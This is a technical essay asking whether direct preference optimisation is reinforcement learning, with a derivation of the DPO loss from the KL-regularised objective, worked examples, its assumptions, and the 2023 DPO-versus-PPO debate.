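# Is direct preference optimisation reinforcement learning? The one-step bandit reduction and its limits

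## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. They called DPO "RL-free", yet they derived it from the same objective that RLHF maximises. Whether DPO is a form of reinforcement learning or an alternative to it has been disputed ever since, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines reinforcement learning.

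A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It generates a response by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating until it samples an end marker. The probability of response y to prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the response's token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whether we treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action, or the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Much of the dispute depends on which of these we choose.

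*The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture by Sharma, one of DPO's inventors, uses the example of summarising a news article about a magnitude 4.2 earthquake near San Francisco. Summary A reports the earthquake, minor damage and no injuries. Summary B says the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires. Summary C gives the magnitude and adds a claim of massive damage. If people could score summaries reliably, A might get 8.0 and B 1.2. But raters may disagree about C, with one giving it 3.2, another 4.1 and another 6.6. Comparisons can be more reliable than scores, so practitioners collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

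### How RLHF works

RLHF usually has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, on roughly 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting model and penalises the model being trained for diverging from a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, π_ref.

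Next comes reward modelling. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The team then trained a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

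With rewards of 8.0 for A and 4.1 for C, the formula predicts that people prefer A to C 98 per cent of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the prediction, because it depends only on their difference. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues describe this step as binary classification, a standard supervised learning problem.

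Reinforcement learning comes in only at the last stage. The model samples responses to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is the KL-regularised objective,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with prompts x from the dataset and responses y from the policy π itself. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained one drifts away. The weight β sets the price of drifting.

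Suppose that A, B and C are the only possible summaries, with rewards of 8.0, 1.2 and 4.1, and that the reference policy gives them invented probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its expected reward is 4.0. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each has an expected reward of 7.5, at a KL divergence of 1.15. This new policy scores 6.3 with β = 1, which is above the reference policy's score of 4.0, but only 2.9 with β = 4.

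*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for penalising drift instead of maximising the reward alone. The penalty helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

### What feedback the learner gets

In supervised learning, the learner gets the right answer for every input, and its guesses don't affect what comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets the earthquake article with a human-written summary to copy. In reward modelling, the reward model gets summaries A and C with the label "A is better".

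A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one step (the name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine). The learner receives a context, picks one action, and gets a reward for that action only. Here the context is the article and the action is a complete summary. A learner that writes C gets 4.1 and can find out that A would have earned 8.0 only by trying A too, so exploration is useful in a way that it isn't in supervised learning. The action does not affect the next context. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with online advertising, where the system picks an ad to suit the page and the reward is a click. In his model, the choice of ad does not affect which page comes next.

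A dueling bandit replaces the reward with a comparison. The learner picks two actions and finds out only which one won. Without scores, "best" needs another definition, and theorists use the von Neumann winner, a policy expected to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Rafailov and colleagues noted that labels in a dueling bandit arrive while the learner is choosing, whereas preference training for language models typically uses a fixed batch of labels.

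A Markov decision process (MDP) has many steps. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends on the action. The aim is to maximise the total reward. Summarising an article can be treated as an MDP, as Murphy sets out, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In this token-level MDP, every reward is zero until the last token, when the learner receives the score for the whole summary. A learner that writes C gets a string of zeros and then 4.1, and working out from these rewards that the trouble began at the word "massive" is a problem of credit assignment.

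The token-level MDP is unusual because its transitions are deterministic. Appending a given token to a given sequence always gives the same result. In conversations and tool use, a user's reply or a program's output comes between the model's actions. The model may be unable to predict it, and some actions are irreversible. The one-step reduction treats a whole response, or even a whole interaction of this kind, as one bandit action.

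Researchers at OpenAI have described much the same training procedure both as a one-step bandit problem and as a sequence of steps. Ouyang and colleagues wrote of "a bandit environment" that presents a prompt, receives a response, produces a reward and ends the episode. Stiennon and colleagues, who included some of the same people and also used PPO, counted each token as a time step. The bandit description did not fit InstructGPT's training closely, since that training applied the KL penalty to each token and used a value function, which predicts the reward still to come.

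### Three senses of the question

"Is it reinforcement learning?" can be a question about the objective, about the algorithm, or about the flow of data.

An objective belongs to reinforcement learning if it is an expected reward over the policy's own outputs. The distribution of those outputs changes with every update, whereas a supervised loss averages over fixed examples from another source. DPO is hard to classify by this definition because its derivation begins with the KL-regularised objective and ends with a classification loss over a fixed set of pairs, in which the model's own probabilities replace a separate reward model.

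The marks of a reinforcement learning algorithm are sampling, policy gradients and, often, value functions. A policy-gradient method in its simplest form samples a response and moves the model's parameters in the direction r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x), which makes well-rewarded responses more probable. PPO adds a value function, so that updates depend on whether a response did better than expected, and a limit beyond which changing a response's probability no longer improves the objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later related method, replaces the value function by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. DPO in its original form has none of these parts and computes a loss over a dataset, much as one does when training a classifier.

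Training methods also differ in whether the learner's actions affect what data it sees next. Offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while online training collects new responses or labels as it goes. On-policy data are sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy data come from another source, such as an older model or a human writer. Offline training depends heavily on coverage, which is the extent to which the data include responses that the policies under consideration are likely to produce. If no pair contains anything like summary C, the data don't directly correct a model that starts to invent claims of massive damage.

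Even PPO only partly meets this last test. It trains on fresh samples, but the scores come from a reward model that learned from human preferences beforehand. *RLHF without RL*, an ICLR blog post, concludes that RLHF itself is not really online reinforcement learning, because the policy serves as its own environment and no new human judgement enters during optimisation. The terms are also used inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues called their set-up "offline" because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, even though PPO sampled new summaries from the policy throughout.

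DPO can therefore count as reinforcement learning by its objective but not by its algorithm. Whether it counts by its data flow depends on how people use it. DPO on fixed pairs does not count, but online DPO does, because it applies the same loss to pairs that the current policy has just generated and a judge has labelled.

### The dispute of late 2023

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO on 29 May 2023, and for some months few people got much out of it. According to Lambert's *Life after DPO* (2024), that changed with two openly released models, Zephyr-β and Tülu 2. Zephyr-β was a small model and the first DPO model to attract wide attention, while Tülu 2 took the method to 70 billion parameters and "started the DPO vs. PPO debate for real". Nathan Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which made Tülu 2. Part of the models' success came from a low learning rate. Both used 5 × 10⁻⁷,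 according to *RLHF progress*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, compared with a general default of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The argument took place largely on Twitter, and Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* records it day by day. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor and RLHF veteran, wrote that DPO was a poor fit for initial training on real data because it lacked exploration and reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, answered a separate objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that DPO still assumes numerical rewards can stand in for pairwise preferences. On 27 November Rafailov listed experiments that someone would have to run publicly before anyone could rank the algorithms. On 29 November the researcher Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary", and a long quarrel followed.

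There was little evidence to argue over. The Starling team had found no significant gain from DPO and strong results from online reinforcement learning, but their starting model had already been through another form of offline preference training. Nvidia reported a slight edge for PPO, but its learning rate for DPO was well above those that had worked elsewhere. Lambert judged neither result conclusive. He asked whether aligning language models requires "the inner workings of reinforcement learning, with value functions, policy gradients, and all", which is a question about the algorithm. He deliberately set aside online versus offline and on-policy versus off-policy as nuances that would add confusion. That was defensible in a Twitter argument, but it left out much of what separates the methods, and Lambert himself contrasts DPO with PPO as "offline vs. online" in the later *Lecture 6*.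 In 2023 he answered those who complained that DPO was not RLHF by saying that RLHF was already further from traditional reinforcement learning than DPO was from RLHF.

Each branch of learning theory has its own guarantees and known failures, and how we classify DPO determines which of them apply to it. A guarantee for a classifier covers its accuracy on pairs like those in the dataset, which does not by itself ensure that the model will write good responses. Guarantees for offline bandits do concern the quality of the resulting policy, but they require coverage, and the policy may fail by favouring actions the data never tested. If the problem has many steps, credit must also be divided among them. The classification matters to developers too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites several comparisons, including *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024),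 that put DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, yet developers still used it in models such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 in late 2025. If they knew why it falls behind, they could decide whether to change the loss, the data or neither.

Researchers take three positions on whether DPO is reinforcement learning. Some say it is supervised learning, regardless of how its loss was derived, because training fits a classifier to labelled pairs. Others treat it as a solution to an offline bandit problem, in which each whole response is an action and the pairs are a record of past comparisons. A third group reads the same loss token by token and interprets it as multi-step reinforcement learning, in which the language model's probabilities encode the value of each next token.

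## How DPO is derived from reward maximisation with a KL penalty

All three camps accept the algebra that leads from the KL-regularised objective to the DPO loss. They disagree about what it shows, mostly because of assumptions made at particular lines, so the important lines below are numbered. The first step is to find the best policy for a known reward. The next is to invert that result to find the reward for which a given policy is best, and the last is to fit that reward to people's choices.

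### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that every possible response y has a known reward r(x, y). Let the policy be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it. The KL-regularised objective for this prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],  (1)

where the sum runs over all responses. The full objective is the average of J over prompts. An unrestricted policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one.

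Lambert goes through the algebra step by step in his textbook. Take a factor of −β outside the sum, write r(x, y)/β as log exp(r(x, y)/β), and merge the two logarithms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).  (2)

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets. But that quantity isn't a probability distribution, because it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum gives one that does:

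π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).  (3)

The sum Z(x) is the partition function. Now put Z(x) · π⋆(y|x) in place of the square brackets in line 2 and split the logarithm again:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).  (4)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference policy and β, but not on π, so only the KL term changes with the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π⋆ is the unique optimum, and its score is β log Z(x).

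*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's responses as it generates them, derives the same solution using calculus. It sets the derivative of line 1 to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one. The solution is unique when β is above zero because the objective is then strictly concave. If β were zero, the solution would no longer be unique, since any policy that chose only among the top-scoring responses would do equally well.

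Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The highest-reward response is the one the reference policy is least likely to produce. With β = 1, line 3 multiplies the reference probabilities by e, 1 and e², which gives 1.36, 0.30 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, Z = 3.14, gives an optimal policy of about (0.43, 0.10, 0.47). Halving β to 0.5 doubles the exponents, and the optimum becomes (0.25, 0.02, 0.73). At β = 0.1, the third response has 99.99 per cent of the probability.

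Line 4 also gives the score of every other policy. With β = 1, the optimum scores log 3.14, or 1.14. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.9 and no penalty, so it scores 0.9. The gap of 0.24 between it and the optimum equals its KL divergence from π⋆. A policy that always gives the third response gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, so it scores 0.39, less than the reference policy.

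β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, so how far the optimal policy moves from the reference depends on both β and how much reward there is to gain. Lambert's description of β as explicitly setting the KL distance leaves out the second factor. In this example, the optimum lies at a divergence of 0.23 from the reference with β = 1 and 0.72 with β = 0.5, and larger rewards would move it further at the same β.

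If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does π⋆, whatever the reward. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this directly from the objective, because the reference policy has a finite score, while any policy that allows a response the reference rules out incurs an infinite penalty. Language models seldom give a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. Suppose two responses are each a hundred tokens long, and each token of one is half as probable as its counterpart in the other. The first response is then about 10³⁰ times less probable. With β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, its reward must be 6.9 higher for the two to be equally probable under π⋆. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with that advantage is preferred in 99.9 per cent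 of comparisons with the other.

### Earlier versions of the formula

Line 3 was not new in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credited it to prior work. One precursor is control as inference, which Levine (2018) explained in a tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. This approach gives each action an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this action was optimal", and sets the probability of a yes to exp(reward). By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a yes is its prior probability times exp(reward), divided by a normalising sum. This is line 3 when the prior is the reference policy and the reward is r/β. Levine traced the idea to Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen, Toussaint and others, who published between 2008 and 2012. His version covers problems with many steps, and the match with inference is exact when transitions are deterministic.

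Roboticists derived the formula by limiting the KL divergence rather than penalising it. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) maximises expected reward while keeping the new policy's KL divergence from the observed data below a fixed bound. The solution multiplies the data distribution by exp(δ/η) and renormalises. The bound determines η, which has the role of β, and δ is the Bellman error, meaning the reward plus the predicted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. A one-step problem has no next state, and the current state's value is the same for every action, so it cancels in the renormalisation and leaves line 3. The method was tested on simulated robot table tennis, where it chose among ready-made strokes. Starting from a policy that succeeded 24 per cent of the time, it could stall at about 39 per cent, while better starting policies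 took it up to 59 per cent. Any method that reweights an existing distribution depends on that distribution in this way.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derived the same exponential form for off-policy reinforcement learning, then fitted a parametric policy to it by what it called supervised regression. DPO, published four years later, also ends in a supervised fit, but the earlier method needed a numerical return for each action, which preference data do not contain.

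In the closest predecessor, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They took the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and π⋆ as the posterior. Maximising line 1 is then variational inference, which means finding the distribution closest to a posterior. Without the KL term, maximising reward collapses the model onto its single best response, even if the reward is perfect. A related method, generative distributional control, gets comparable results by minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(π⋆ ‖ π). This divergence averages over the target's responses instead of the policy's, so it isn't an expected reward. To Korbak and colleagues, it therefore seemed that these methods work because they minimise divergence, and that "calling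 it RL is just a redescription".

Their argument explains well why the KL term matters, but it doesn't settle the classification. Line 4 shows that "maximise penalised reward" and "approach the posterior" describe the same function of π, up to a constant, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either description. The objective is still an average over the policy's own outputs, which is how reinforcement learning defines its objectives. It is unusual because the averaged quantity includes the policy's own log-probability, so it changes with the policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for an agent's whole sequence of states, crediting Korbak and colleagues and the control-as-inference literature.

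### Reading a reward off a policy

Line 3 gives the optimal policy, but nobody can sample from it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by searching for the optimum with samples. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving line 3 for the reward. Take the logarithm of both sides, multiply by β and rearrange:

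r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).  (5)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The table gives it for the three-response example.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | π⋆ at β = 1 | Implicit reward at β = 1 | π⋆ at β = 0.5 | Implicit reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.433 | −0.143 | 0.248 | −0.351 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.096 | −1.143 | 0.020 | −1.351 |
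| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.649 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the true one by β log Z(x), which is 1.143 at β = 1 and 1.351 at β = 0.5. This offset is the same for every response, so the differences between rewards are exactly right at both values of β. The third response's reward is 1 higher than the first's, and the first's is 1 higher than the second's.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only these differences. Substitute line 5 for both rewards, and β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

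P(y₁ preferred to y₂)
= σ(β log(π⋆(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π⋆(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β log Z(x))
= σ(β log(π⋆(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π⋆(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).  (6)

The intractable sum has cancelled out, so anyone who had the optimal policy could predict people's choice between two responses from four probabilities, two from π⋆ and two from π_ref. Line 6 gives a probability of σ(0.857 + 0.143), or 73 per cent, that people prefer the third response to the first, the same as the true rewards give.

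Of course nobody has the optimal policy. DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],  (7)

with the average taken over the pairs in the dataset. This is the reward-modelling loss from RLHF with the implicit reward written in. Lambert thinks people often miss this: DPO trains a reward model, and the language model is that reward model. The same cancellation works for rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. It does not extend to other kinds of feedback. Murphy considers this DPO's main drawback, since policy-gradient methods can use any reward, including a program's check that an answer is correct.

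Line 7 has no separate KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the constraint as implicit in the reference model, which is algebraically correct. But the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so it never measures how far the policy's own responses have drifted. *FestDPO* (2026) states that the objectives in lines 1 and 7 share the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model. They are still different functions of the policy, and away from that optimum they can rank two policies differently.

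### What each training step does

Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward of the policy in training, and u for r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l), the quantity inside σ in line 7. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference policy doesn't change during training, so its terms drop out of the gradient, leaving

∇L(θ) = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))].  (8)

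Training moves θ against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Policy-gradient methods also use ∇ log π terms, but here both responses come from the dataset.

The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is the weight on each pair. It equals the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. At the start of training, π_θ and π_ref are the same, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the policy has in the right order by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and a pair in the wrong order by the same margin has 0.95. (The appendix of the original paper swaps the two responses inside σ, which would give the largest weights to pairs the policy already has right. The main text is correct.)

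The weights also explain where training stops. Suppose the policy in the example has reached π⋆ with β = 1, and many raters compare the third response with the first. They prefer the third in 73 per cent of comparisons, each with a weight of 0.27, and the first in the other 27 per cent, each with a weight of 0.73. The two sets of comparisons push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays where it is. If the raters always agreed, the loss would keep driving the two probabilities further apart.

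Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method with no such weights, which raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x). When they trained a model this way to summarise Reddit posts, its summaries consisted largely of the word "when" repeated. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce an unweighted loss by making rejected responses less probable, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's output. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks towards zero as its margin grows.

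### Why dropping the partition function loses nothing

An ordinary reward model can output any number for any response. DPO's implicit reward is more restricted because π_θ has to be a probability distribution. Rafailov and colleagues show that it can still match any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and such a term changes neither the preferences between responses nor the optimal policy.

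Rafailov et al. call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Their Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since f(x) cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, since adding f(x) multiplies both the numerator in line 3 and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). So f can't be determined from preference data, but it isn't needed to find the optimal policy.

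By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), provided that β and all the reference probabilities are above zero. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), by line 5, and the result is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. In the example, this turns (1, 0, 2) into (−0.143, −1.143, 0.857). With these new rewards, the terms of the partition function are 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471, which are the optimal probabilities and so sum to one.

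Each class has only one reward with Z(x) = 1. Adding a nonzero f(x) to that reward would multiply all the probabilities by exp(f(x)/β), so they would no longer sum to one. Setting Z(x) = 1 is therefore a convention for choosing one reward to represent each class.

That choice does affect PPO. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it makes a simple policy-gradient update far noisier, because the update strongly favours every sampled response, good or bad. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward would remove the problem, but PPO can't compute that quantity and has to approximate it, usually with a learned value function, which can be hard to train. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for PPO's instability. DPO's implicit reward needs no such correction.

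### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Theorem 1 allows π to be any distribution, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so it can represent only some distributions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that in this case, given unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predictions best match the raters' choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. Maximising line 1 instead finds the representable policy with the smallest KL divergence from π⋆, by line 4. Both methods find π⋆ if the network can represent it, but otherwise they may find different policies.

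Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more probable only by making the second less probable. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Raters usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second response less probable even though it has the highest reward. Their proof assumes a large β, but the same thing happens with β = 1. In that case, if the dataset compares only the first and third responses, θ ends at 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Maximising line 1 over the same parameter would lower θ and raise the expected reward.

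The one-parameter example shows that clean and unlimited data are not enough to make DPO equivalent to RLHF, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a network with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues do report that AuxDPO, their modified loss with extra variables to correct the problem, consistently beats DPO on language-model tasks.

PPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimum of line 1 either. Rafailov and colleagues tested both methods on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six preference pairs from each set of four. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. No policy can get more reward than the true optimum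 at a given divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of it. DPO did better even though the labels broke one of its assumptions. The more positive continuation was always labelled as preferred, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model raters sometimes choose the worse one.

### The assumptions, line by line

The algebra up to line 6 needs only assumptions 1 to 4 below. Assumptions 5 to 8 are needed when a developer replaces π⋆ with a network and fits line 7 to a dataset.

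1. Each prompt leads to one action. Line 1 gives a single reward to the whole response and compares π with π_ref on the response as a unit. This works when the model writes the entire response, but a user's reply or a program's output in the middle would bring in probabilities that the policy does not control.

2. The reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Otherwise the log-ratio in line 5 is undefined for some responses, and no amount of reward can make them possible in line 3.

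3. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If they answered different prompts, line 6 would still contain β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂), which nobody can compute.

4. People choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Line 6 relies on this when it passes a difference in rewards through σ. A different link between rewards and choices would give a different loss, and if people's preferences run in a circle, no reward fits them.

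5. The data cover the relevant responses. Line 1 averages over responses from the policy, but line 7 averages over pairs in the dataset. If no pair in the three-response example included the third response, the loss would fix the ratio between the first two probabilities and leave the third free to take any value. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference policy. When they had to use a public dataset from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference.

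6. The network can represent π⋆, or at least a policy with the same implicit reward differences on every pair. This is realisability, and it enters when π_θ replaces π⋆ between lines 6 and 7.

7. Training finds the exact minimum of line 7. The derivation identifies π_θ with the optimal policy only at that minimum, so it gives no guarantee for a run that stops early. With a limited number of labels, even the exact minimum is only an estimate of π⋆.

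8. The dataset and the reference policy are fixed in advance. Line 8 treats both as constants. A fixed reference also lets developers compute its log-probabilities once, before training starts, which by Lambert's account halves peak memory use. If the pairs come from the policy in training, the distribution behind the average in line 7 changes with θ, and line 8 leaves out the effect of that change.

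## The case that DPO is supervised learning

DPO's training code looks like a classifier's if you read it without the derivation. The loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published is about ten lines long, and the training loop feeds it batches of 64 preference pairs from a fixed dataset without generating any text.

Rafailov and colleagues describe this as training "without reinforcement learning", and both the code and the statistics support that description. Minimising the loss in line 7 is maximum likelihood estimation, the same method used to fit logistic regression. Known results about Bradley–Terry models therefore apply to DPO. One is consistency, which means that under suitable assumptions the estimate approaches the true value as the number of labels grows.

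Theorists who compare DPO with RLHF often describe DPO as supervised learning. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) refers to its "inherent supervised learning (offline and RL-free) nature". *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a trajectory-level classification problem", where a trajectory is a prompt with its complete response. On this view, the objective in line 1 only explains how the loss was derived.

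### The original experiments

The supervised description became popular partly because DPO worked. Rafailov and colleagues compared it on film reviews with PPO, fine-tuning on preferred continuations alone, and the unweighted method, called unlikelihood training. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence. They did 22 training runs in all, varying how closely each method kept the policy to the reference. They set PPO's target KL divergence between 3 and 12 and DPO's β between 0.05 and 5. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its divergence from the reference on test prompts.

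Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's poorer results to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. That may explain the results in the runs with a learned reward, but not in those where PPO had the true scores.

The second test used Reddit posts and the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant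 improvement.

A gap of four points is small given how much GPT-4's judgements depended on its prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time if the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47 per cent if it did not. People chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. They agreed with one another in 65 per cent of cases, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4.

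The third comparison tested the two Reddit-trained policies on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 31 per cent at 0.25, compared with 26 and 23 per cent for PPO. PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without human labels, which might be expected to help it with unfamiliar text. Rafailov and colleagues called the result "initial evidence" that DPO generalises about as well as PPO.

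*Direct Preference Optimization* has no proper PPO baseline for its last task, single replies in a dialogue. The public PPO model tested did no better than an untuned Pythia-2.8B, the model from which DPO was trained. As a rough substitute, the paper uses a procedure that generates 128 responses to each prompt and lets a reward model pick the best. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which takes much more computation.

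These experiments show that a supervised loss could replace PPO as people ran it in 2023, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The underlying problem may still be one of reinforcement learning, since supervised methods can sometimes solve such problems.

### What sampling adds in RLHF

A second argument, made by Mischa Panchenko in a post for ICLR Blogposts, is that RLHF itself involved less reinforcement learning than its name suggests. A robot that tries to grasp a cup gets new information about the cup from the attempt. In the last stage of RLHF, the model being trained generates the response, and a function that the developers have already fitted to human rankings scores it. The only outside information is those rankings, which were all collected before this stage began. Panchenko concludes that RLHF is "more reminiscent of offline RL or supervised learning than of online RL". He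 also points out that environments barely appear in trl and trlx, two popular software libraries for RLHF.

Swamy and colleagues put the same point in terms of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Write T for people's true preferences, D for the labelled pairs, R for the reward model and S for the responses that it has scored. D depends on T, R is computed from D, and S depends on T only through R, if we take the starting model as given. The theorem then states that

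I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) ≤ I(T; D),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose people have compared earthquake summaries A and C, and the reward model gives a score of 5 to a new summary that nobody has read. The score is an extrapolation from the existing labels, and a million more such scores would reveal nothing further about what people prefer. Training a reward model can lose information, and sampling can't restore it. Swamy and colleagues add that, given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the optimal policy without sampling at all, by working backwards from the ends of all possible responses.

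One of the open questions Lambert listed in Interconnects in late 2023 was how DPO makes up for the lack of feedback from generated samples. If the reward model is fixed, DPO in principle has no missing information to make up for.

The argument does not apply when information comes in from outside during training, for example when people label the new responses or a program runs the model's code and reports whether it works. Panchenko therefore makes an exception for tool use and robotics.

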